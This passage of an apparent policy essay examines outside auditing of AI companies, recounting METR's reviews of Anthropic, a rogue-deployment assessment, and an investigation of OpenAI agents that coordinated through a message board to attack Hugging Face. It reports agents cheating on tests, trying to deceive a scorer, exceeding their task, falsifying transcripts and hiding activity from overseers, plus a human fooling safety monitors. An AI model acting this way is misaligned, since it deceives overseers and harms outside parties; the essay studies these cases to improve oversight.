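Weakening a model's internal representation of being tested has a similar problem. If the model then misbehaves more, this may be how it behaves in real use, or the intervention may have disturbed it in some other way. The false confessions in AuditBench are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. An auditor could check by making an equally large but unrelated change to the activations and seeing whether misbehaviour rises just as much.

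A model's outputs can still be good evidence that it has a dangerous capability. If it writes a working attack, that shows it is able to, whatever it thought the exercise was for. A low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability if it has a reason to hold back. In that case, results from the sandbagging games favour fine-tuning the model over prompting it more.

An output-only test for hidden tendencies in a model like Mythos 5.2 mostly measures how the model behaves when it thinks someone may be checking. A model that misbehaves even then is plainly a problem, but a clean result now needs other evidence to support it. Auditors can get some of that evidence by changing what the model believes about the test and measuring how much its behaviour changes, as peralice did using only a prompt. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is more direct because it doesn't depend on a probe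 or on a test convincingly disguised as real use, but outsiders can repeat it only if the company lets them see what its models did in real use.

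## What outsiders found in companies' internal records

Companies have opened their internal records to outsiders a few times since 2025. Three cases best show what access adds: a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk, an assessment of four companies at once, and an investigation at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. METR took part in all three, so the evidence comes largely from one organisation, which has an interest in doing more of this work.

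### A wrong answer about Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the company's deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways a model could do this, such as poisoning the training data of future models. Much of its argument was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complicated work and couldn't hide its reasoning while doing it.

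For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. The two sides talked over a shared Slack channel and in calls.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned the model's chain of thought. For instance, METR asked whether training had ever penalised the model for reasoning about deception, which could have taught it to hide such reasoning.

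Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's published review lists three significant disagreements, and two of them rest partly on the training pressure. METR thought Opus 4 might hide a bad goal out of habit, without needing to reason about it, so an innocent chain of thought was weaker evidence than Anthropic had claimed. It also thought the model might recognise tests without ever mentioning them, which would weaken Anthropic's alignment results. This made METR slightly less confident that the risk was very low, but it still agreed with that conclusion, mostly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

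A remote tester could have read all of Opus 4's reasoning without learning any of this. But Anthropic didn't know either, at least when it first answered. METR got the correction by asking a precise question and not accepting a short reply, both of which it could do by message.

Access to private information also made METR more confident on some points. For example, METR agreed that the argument covered Opus 4.1 because of details that Anthropic left out of the public version. But it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

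METR tried to verify the checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR was also free to contact other staff. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is a very weak check, but the method seems good and would take little effort to repeat with ten people.

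The published review also lists fewer problems than METR found. An earlier version listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some by then. Call Reports similarly include bank examiners' corrections without showing that they were made.

METR did a similar exercise in March 2026, again with an unredacted report and other materials, and described it in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It had much less material in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They call their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the company's report can judge whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but can do little to check whether the evidence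 is right.

### Four companies at once

In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Nobody could determine this by testing released models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence for the four companies together. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and also provided:

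- information about how they used agents in their own work;
- reports of incidents that they hadn't made public;
- details of how their models were built;
- statements that they hadn't deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible;
- descriptions of their monitoring, and of cases where a model's reasoning had been misleading.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

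Some of the evidence could have come from remote testing. METR ran six benchmarks and set the agents eight open-ended challenges, and found that the agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. It also found that they often cheated or overstepped their instructions on hard tasks. But METR gave little weight to benchmarks for such behavior and relied more on real incidents, some of which it knew about only because the companies had told it privately.

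Details of how the models were built mattered most for judging whether monitoring would work. A remote tester can forbid a model to reason in text and measure how much worse it does, as METR did on four benchmarks. This doesn't rule out that the model could reason at length internally if it had to. The companies' information ruled out long chains of step-by-step internal reasoning, so an agent would have to write out any complicated plan where a monitor could read it.

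A METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. The arrangement was close to what GovAI later proposed for embedded evaluators. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had had access to the researcher's notes, as they do to a model's reasoning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

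The test covered one company and one human, who was probably better at stealth than the models of the time. The reassuring half of the result also depends on the company monitoring its agents' reasoning, which OpenAI wasn't doing on its cybersecurity tests that summer.

The assessment was also soon out of date. It covered February and March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May. According to OpenAI's later technical report on the Hugging Face incident, on 12 May one of its agents left the first known note asking other agents for help, and by the end of the month agents had set up an improvised message board. METR could have been right about March and still have missed something that mattered by the time the report came out. Even a later assessment would have depended on OpenAI noticing the notes and choosing to mention them.

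### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. In each exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises are impossible to solve through the specified flaw.

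OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for downloading software. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of them used the system to organise an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face, which had no access to OpenAI, discovered the break-in before OpenAI noticed it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be the attackers.

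At the end of July, OpenAI let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on site over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

The investigators estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. No remote tester could have examined the research model beforehand. The investigators couldn't query it afterwards either, because OpenAI had blocked all access to it, even for its own researchers.

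METR's remote tests in June had given some warning by showing how often Sol cheated. A company could reasonably have concluded that Sol would look for ways around an impossible exercise. But METR's published results describe agents cheating on their own tasks, which gives little idea of what a thousand agents might do once they can talk to each other.

### What each visit added

OpenAI originally planned one visit of two days. The investigators asked for more data, and OpenAI invited them back twice.

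| Visit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; 150,000 entries from the message board, then all 1.2 million | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | Much the same data, with more time and faster AI analysis | A clearer picture of the agents' reasoning, and evidence that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, overlapping with the earlier ones | A nearly complete chronology, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

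Each transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning, and many are extremely long. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, so together they make up only about 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a sensible way to find agents that attacked Hugging Face but likely to miss those that had organised or prepared the attack. To see how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those.

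A sample of 15 is too small for a precise estimate, and the true share could plausibly have been from 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30 percent. It then collected a new set using a much simpler rule that included any ExploitGym agent whose transcript mentioned the message board during the week of the attack. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 random messages to agents in their data. If the data had covered only 95 percent of messages, they would have matched at least 99 about 4 percent of the time.

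They could make this check because they had two records of the same events. With the transcripts alone, they would have found it much harder to tell that most of the relevant ones were missing, and OpenAI's staff might not have realised it either. An auditor who gets files chosen by the company should therefore ask for a second record that the company didn't choose in the same way. METR had tried something similar at Anthropic in 2025, but could compare written answers with only one employee's account.

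With the wider data, the investigators also corrected their misreading of "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages and reasoning. They at first took it for a phase of some large joint project. On their last visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had taken over from the founder of the message board and was assigning work to other agents.

During its active periods, this agent sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. The correction matters for prevention because a company might stop much of this activity by finding a few busy coordinators, whereas a plan that came from the whole group would be harder to interrupt. However, this agent wasn't one of the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face.

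The investigators also discovered late that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but more thorough falsification would be harder to spot. An earlier search for deception had missed the problem, and they found it by going back over the results. So the extra time probably helped, as did the extra transcripts.

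### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face already had the answers to the exercises. Within hours of setting up the main message board on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the media had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the exercises, which would most obviously mean that the agents wanted the answers.

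The agents could have passed by submitting these flags, because OpenAI hadn't set up any check on how they got them. But the agents expected an automated scorer to check this, so they held the flags back. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, puts more emphasis on the agents' inference that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. The agents may have had both motives, since there were more than a thousand of them and one had looked for a useful dataset early on. But the order of events favours the investigators' account, because the agents had confirmed their method for producing flags well before they got into Hugging Face.

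The transcripts also show that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon took part. Some risked failing their own exercise to run experiments that would help the others. The investigators searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

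Hugging Face's own logs could show what the attacking agents took, but an auditor would need the agents' reasoning to see that they knew it was out of bounds and that hardly any of them thought of telling someone. Training pressure could make that reasoning unreliable as evidence, which is a good reason for auditors to ask about training first.

### What the terms left out

The investigation answered seven questions that the two sides had agreed on in advance. Three basic questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether the exercises contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last of these. The other four covered the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration, and any attempts at concealment.

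OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The investigators couldn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had responded. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for each dataset.

These exclusions removed most of what the outsiders might have learned about the company itself, as opposed to its agents. The public knows about OpenAI's missed warnings mainly because OpenAI disclosed them:

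- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the download system as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the download system had failed under the load, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

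The agents started organising again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner, and says that the leaders in charge of incidents hadn't understood why the message board mattered.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, because it reflects badly on the company and outsiders might never have found it. But nobody independent has confirmed that the list is complete. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job. They also didn't examine what happened on 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

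In early September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, with edits going back to May. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, OpenAI had apparently known for many months. If the investigators had been free to ask in August whether anything similar had happened elsewhere, they might have learned about the wiki then by asking someone who knew.

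OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* quotes Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that the company "redacted many important details" about the incident.

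The investigators also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The same concern probably influences most evaluators who come by invitation.

### AI tools read most of the evidence

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. OpenAI also had to turn off Sol's filters against hacking because they interfered with the work.

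The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with many mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to take the side of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one analysis didn't make clear that an attacking agent was being deceptive when it sent Hugging Face a malicious change with a harmless-looking description.

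Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Another company's model would have been a useful check if OpenAI had been willing to send its transcripts to that company.

The investigators had too much material to read even in summary form. They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, and had little time to use the results of three. One of those three was for agents evading security monitoring. They had results from a smaller version of that search on the earlier transcripts, but their published findings are weakest on this subject, which an AI company's safety staff would particularly want to know about.

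The main figures are more reliable than the anecdotes. Counting messages and matching them to their authors is fairly mechanical, and OpenAI independently checked some of the work. It also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which the investigators used to test the times they had reconstructed. Their judgements about what an agent intended depend much more on which passages Sol selected and how it explained them.

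### What needed the records and what needed the staff

The main findings about the agents came from records. The staff helped the investigators understand what those records were and supplied some things the records didn't contain.

| Finding | What produced it | Did it require a visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Training may have put pressure on Opus 4's reasoning | METR's follow-up question, and Anthropic's search for an answer | No |
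| A person could fool Anthropic's monitors | Weeks of hands-on tests with internal access | Unclear, since a company could allow remote logins |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Transcripts and the message board | Only if the company keeps the data on its premises |
| The early transcripts covered a minority of the attack | A comparison between the two records | Only if the company keeps the data on its premises |
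| OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases | A remark by an OpenAI researcher | No, but it might not have come up otherwise |

Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. One mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which could explain why they accepted orders from strangers on a message board. Several said that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. Neither fact was within the agreed scope, and an auditor with only the July transcripts would have had no particular reason to ask about May.

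Staff also helped with the records. The investigators didn't have the other 18.8 million entries from the download system, so an OpenAI researcher went through that data with them to confirm that they weren't missing more messages. OpenAI also explained how it had picked the early transcripts. A remote auditor could have got all of this in writing or by video call, if staff busy with an emergency had answered promptly.

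While writing up their findings, the investigators wanted to identify which agent had told another to look for Hugging Face passwords. They could give only a likely answer, because they had left OpenAI's premises and apparently couldn't look it up from outside.

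## Whether the auditor must be in the building

The investigators could have looked up that last detail from home if OpenAI had let them log in from there. They lost their access when they left the building, so we can't tell from their experience whether it mattered more to have access or to be on site. If two auditors had identical rights to the same models, files and staff, but one worked in the company's office and the other at home over a secure connection, they would learn the same things from any record they both thought to open.

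### What a desk in the office adds

An auditor in the office probably has a better idea of what to examine. OpenAI's investigators learned that the company had trained some agents to collaborate when a researcher happened to mention it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing".

A remote auditor can have unplanned conversations too, if the company lets them read its internal chat and call people without an appointment. People may be more guarded on a video call than over lunch, though that is a guess. Even in the office, an auditor can talk to employees informally only if the rules allow it. In OpenAI's pilot, Apollo Research's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI told NPR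 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally.

Working alongside engineers also helps an auditor find out which records exist. The best check in the Hugging Face investigation compared the agents' transcripts with their message board, and an auditor who had never heard of the message board couldn't have asked for it. A company could give remote auditors an inventory of its logs, with a description of what each one records and how long the company keeps it. This would take little effort, and auditors in the office could use it too. But an inventory lists only what somebody recognises as a record. OpenAI's agents left their messages in a system for downloading software, which few people would have listed as a place to look for conversations.

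Working on site can also make an audit faster. Suppose an auditor has twelve questions, each depending on the answer to the last. If someone at the next desk answers each in ten minutes, the auditor finishes in two hours. If each answer takes a working day to arrive by email, the same questions take twelve days, or 40 percent of a six-week assessment. Most of that difference comes from how quickly staff reply, which a company can fix by promising remote auditors an answer within the hour. Being on site doesn't guarantee quick replies either, since a busy engineer can ignore someone at the next desk.

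The last advantage is harder to replace. If a company refuses to let some material leave its premises, such as weights or raw transcripts, an auditor has to go there to see it. But the company sets this rule, so whether auditors have to be in the building depends partly on whether the rule is a good one.

### Banks whose supervisors moved away

Bank supervisors have more experience of working at a distance, but little of their evidence separates the effect of distance from that of other changes that accompany it. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what banks did after a US regulator closed the field offices that supervised them. The banks paid out cash, relied more on borrowed money, and became more likely to fail. Local supervisors can collect better information, but they can also grow too close to the banks. In this case, the harm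 from losing information seems to have outweighed any benefit from greater independence.

This is the most relevant bank study, but it is still indirect. After a field office closes, examiners can travel from the next nearest one, but visits become more expensive and the bank may also lose the examiners who knew it best. The study is therefore good evidence that a nearby supervisor restrains a bank, but weaker evidence that an examiner learns more from a bank's files by reading them at the bank.

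Demartis compares on-site with remote work, as do Beyhaghi and colleagues. These comparisons address that question more directly, but neither settles it, for the reasons already given.

The pandemic showed that bank examiners could work remotely, but not whether they found as many problems that way. In March 2020 US agencies stopped sending examiners into banks, and the Federal Reserve suspended most regular examinations of banks with less than $100 billion in assets until June. Examiners then did much of their work from home. On-site examinations stopped at nearly every bank at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Governments were also supporting borrowers on a huge scale, and no insured US bank failed in 2021 or 2022, so there were no failures in those years that remote examiners could have missed.

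A better test would look at what examiners found when they returned. If the banks that had gone longest without a visit then corrected more of their old reports, remote examiners had probably been missing problems. Gunther and Moore's method of comparing the first and final versions of a filing would suit this test well.

An AI auditor may lose less by working remotely than a bank examiner does, because agents' transcripts and a model's training records are already digital. But an engineer's opinion of the company's monitoring is no easier to get remotely than a loan officer's opinion of a borrower.

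### How an auditor's access can help an attacker

The stronger argument for working on site is security. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer this arrangement because the company keeps full control over who can access its weights and training data, but they considered it unfeasible at the time. AI has no international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments may treat foreign inspectors as spies.

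That objection mostly concerns inspectors whom a company has to admit. Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators in despite it, and the paper itself recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. The difficulty remains for foreign regulators, as the reported American objections to British testing in 2026 suggest.

Tlaie and Farrell sort the threats to remote evaluations by how capable the attacker is and how deliberate the act. At the bottom, someone accidentally posts an access key publicly. In the middle, a criminal might trick an evaluator into revealing a password. At the top, a government might break into the evaluator's systems to steal the weights, or work out details of the model from how long its computations take. An evaluator that tests several companies' models would be a particularly attractive target, because one break-in could expose the passwords to all of them.

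RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* rates these dangers for different kinds of access. It draws on three online workshops held in late 2025, with funding from Google. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Part of the rating scheme looks like this:

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Login left active |
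|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | – | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation results | – | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are expert opinion, and RUSI says that some of the threats are hypothetical. A dash can't mean there is no danger, since a forgotten account that could still read a model's weights would be a problem. The risk of tampering is rated "high" but could probably be lower, because an auditor who wants to fine-tune a model can work on a separate copy that the company deletes afterwards. RUSI recommends isolating this work.

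RUSI's real-world examples mostly involve ordinary hacking and misuse. The example closest to an evaluator's access is Meta's 2023 release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, after which the whole model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. This leak is a good reason not to give outsiders copies of the weights, but much weaker evidence against a remote session in which the weights stay on the company's servers.

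Working on site removes only some of these risks. An auditor in the office still has a login that someone could steal or that the company could forget to cancel, and can still remember ideas after leaving. In December 2026 EconoTimes carried a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems were highly vulnerable to state hackers. If so, keeping auditors on site protects the weights only from attacks that come through the auditors.

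Security measures can also hinder an audit. RUSI recommends that evaluators ask only for what their task requires, and that companies make it technically difficult to extract anything more. This suits a test with a fixed list of questions, but an auditor trying to find out whether there are records they don't know about can't say in advance what they will need. A company could also use the same principle to refuse almost any awkward request.

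### When the models got out of outside tests

In the security failures during OpenAI's outside tests in 2026, the models got out through the evaluators' own test environments. Nobody is known to have broken in through the evaluators' access.

In August, OpenAI (2026) described two cases from a hacking exercise run by the UK's AISI. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off. AISI told the agents which simulated networks to attack but not how they could use the real internet. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol reused a password-like token that another company's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, though the setup didn't work.

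The testing company Irregular meant to run its exercise offline and told the models they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake gave them one. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so a model broke into the real site and used login details it found there.

Moving such tests into the developer's building might not have helped, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from the company's own tests that month and attacked Hugging Face. AISI at least caught its problem itself, when its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began. Staff contained the activity within about an hour.

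But the incidents weaken one argument for remote testing, that it leaves less to secure. A tester who runs agents on their own machines with the safeguards off has to contain those agents, and a small organisation may find this harder than protecting a password. OpenAI responded by reviewing how it decides on requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, and what isolation and monitoring it expects of testers. As a result, outside testers may face stricter conditions wherever they work.

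### Secure rooms and watched sessions

In a secure room, an auditor works on a company computer that files can't be copied from. The auditor can read raw material and follow up anything that looks odd, and the company checks any notes before they leave the room. This is the best arrangement for browsing, but using the auditor's own software or consulting a colleague elsewhere is awkward, and the auditor may be unable to check a detail later while writing the report.

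A monitored remote session can allow nearly the same work as an on-site visit. The auditor sees images of a desktop running on the company's servers and controls it by keyboard, while the files stay on those servers. The company can require a physical security key, record the session, and make the account expire on a set date.

It can also limit how fast data leaves. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, stored as one byte each, and the company caps the connection at one million bits per second. A thief who got hold of the auditor's account would need

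8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 93 days of continuous copying, which the company should notice. The cap does nothing to protect a secret that fits on one page, because an auditor at home can photograph the screen. For material like that, a company has a fair argument for insisting on a room.

Both arrangements let the company see which files an auditor opens, and so guess what the auditor suspects. An auditor who worries about this could open many irrelevant files to hide their suspicions, though this would take time. A better solution would be for someone independent to keep the logs and show them to the company only after a suspected leak.

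### Computing on data that nobody can read

Other methods let an auditor get an answer without seeing the material. The most practical is probably the trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The company puts in the model, the auditor puts in the test questions, and only the score comes out. This prevents the company from training its model on the questions and the auditor from stealing the weights. Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising way to protect the inputs, but in March 2025 they didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. By May 2026, RUSI's framework listed it as a control for access to weights but gave no results at that scale.

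Homomorphic encryption goes further by computing on encrypted numbers, so the machine never holds them unencrypted. Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models.

Secure multi-party computation lets several companies calculate a joint figure without revealing their own. Suppose three companies have had 12, 7 and 20 serious incidents, and an auditor wants the total. Each company splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.

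| Invented numbers | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50 | −31 | −7 | 12 |
| Company B | −20 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Company C | 4 | 33 | −17 | 20 |
| Sum of the pieces | 34 | 17 | −12 | 39 |

The companies publish only the bottom row, and the auditor adds 34, 17 and −12 to get 39. No company has seen another's number. But the method would also hide a false entry, such as Company C entering 20 incidents when it had 40, so somebody still has to check the records behind each number.

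Differential privacy protects individual records by adding random noise to a published result. For a simple count, a standard method adds noise whose typical size is 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. That hardly matters if a model misbehaved 3,000 times, but if it misbehaved 3 times, the auditor might see a 0 or a 6. The noise therefore obscures the rare events that auditors often care about most.

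Cryptography can help more with the complaint that a company may supply the wrong model. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. If the company commits to the fingerprint before the test, an auditor can later confirm that the released weights are the same ones. A single extra training step would change the fingerprint, though, without showing whether the change to the model mattered. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle also show that the fingerprinted model passed a given test, without revealing the weights. Tlaie and Farrell say it remains to be seen whether such proofs can work for the largest language models.

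All of these methods require the auditor to know the question in advance, so they suit tests that an auditor wants to repeat on every new model. They would have been little use for working out what "PHASEONE" meant, because the investigators had to read a lot of messages before they knew there was anything to ask. A secure room or a monitored session is much better for investigations like that, and the choice between them matters less than what the auditor is allowed to open.

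### The arrangements at OpenAI

OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessments includes a secure, on-site environment. Transluce gets temporary workspace in OpenAI's offices and uses devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each assessor and can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will read raw chains of thought, but it also gives OpenAI some say over who assesses it.

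Transluce can run some of its own tools and tests on the models it gets, which avoids one of the usual drawbacks of a secure room. If Transluce and OpenAI can't agree on access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The other pilots also bring outsiders to the data. OpenAI says that assessors, depending on their task, may get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with the people responsible (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will use its own platform to study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can choose its own priorities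 within that run and sample from checkpoints.

Much of this access is deeper than any that remote testers have described receiving, but each assessor gets it only for an agreed subject. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo considers the limits on its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo can learn little about the other parts if it can't examine them, even with four months in the building.

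The pilots could still help show how much being on site helps auditors. For each finding, the assessors could record whether they first heard of the evidence from a file they had requested, an answer to a question or a chance remark, and if they could have got it remotely. If nearly everything came from files, companies could offer the same access remotely to many more auditors. If the important leads mostly came from chance remarks, that would be a good reason to keep assessors in the office and let them talk to anyone who approaches them.

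## Whether findings are published and acted on

US bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath without the bank's approval. They found serious faults at Silicon Valley Bank, but it failed in March 2023 before fixing them.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

The bank mostly served technology companies and their investors. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning.

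The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own work that April, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The main steps were:

| When | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about the bank's plans for a shortage of cash |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings about weak board oversight, risk management and internal audit |
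| August 2022 | Rated the bank's governance and controls deficient, and began preparing an agreement to make it fix them |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding about the bank's unreliable model of interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had 31 findings still open when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks |

The agreement still wasn't ready when the bank failed, seven months after supervisors began work on it. Supervisors were also slow to act on interest rate risk. In 2020 and 2021, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating for managing this risk, but the bank failed before they did so.

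In his review, Barr mainly blames the bank's board and managers. When the bank's model showed that its interest-rate risk was too high, the managers changed the model's assumptions to make the risk look smaller. But Barr also says that supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it tripled in size, and didn't make it fix known problems quickly enough. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr connects this to looser rules and a change of attitude at the Fed after a 2018 law.

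Barr favoured stricter rules, which is a reason for some caution about that last explanation. But the Government Accountability Office, which isn't part of the Fed, also concluded that supervisors had found problems but hadn't escalated them adequately.

More access probably wouldn't have saved the bank. Its public accounts showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire equity. OpenAI had a similar lapse before the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff saw the agents' message board in May, but the leaders in charge of incidents didn't understand why it mattered. An outside evaluator who had seen the message board that month would have had to convince the same leaders.

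### Why some examiners are more lenient

Supervisors sometimes fail to act because they judge a bank too leniently. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues tested this in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) by comparing how federal and state examiners rate the same bank. They could do this because a rule makes the two kinds of examiner take turns at many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's health.

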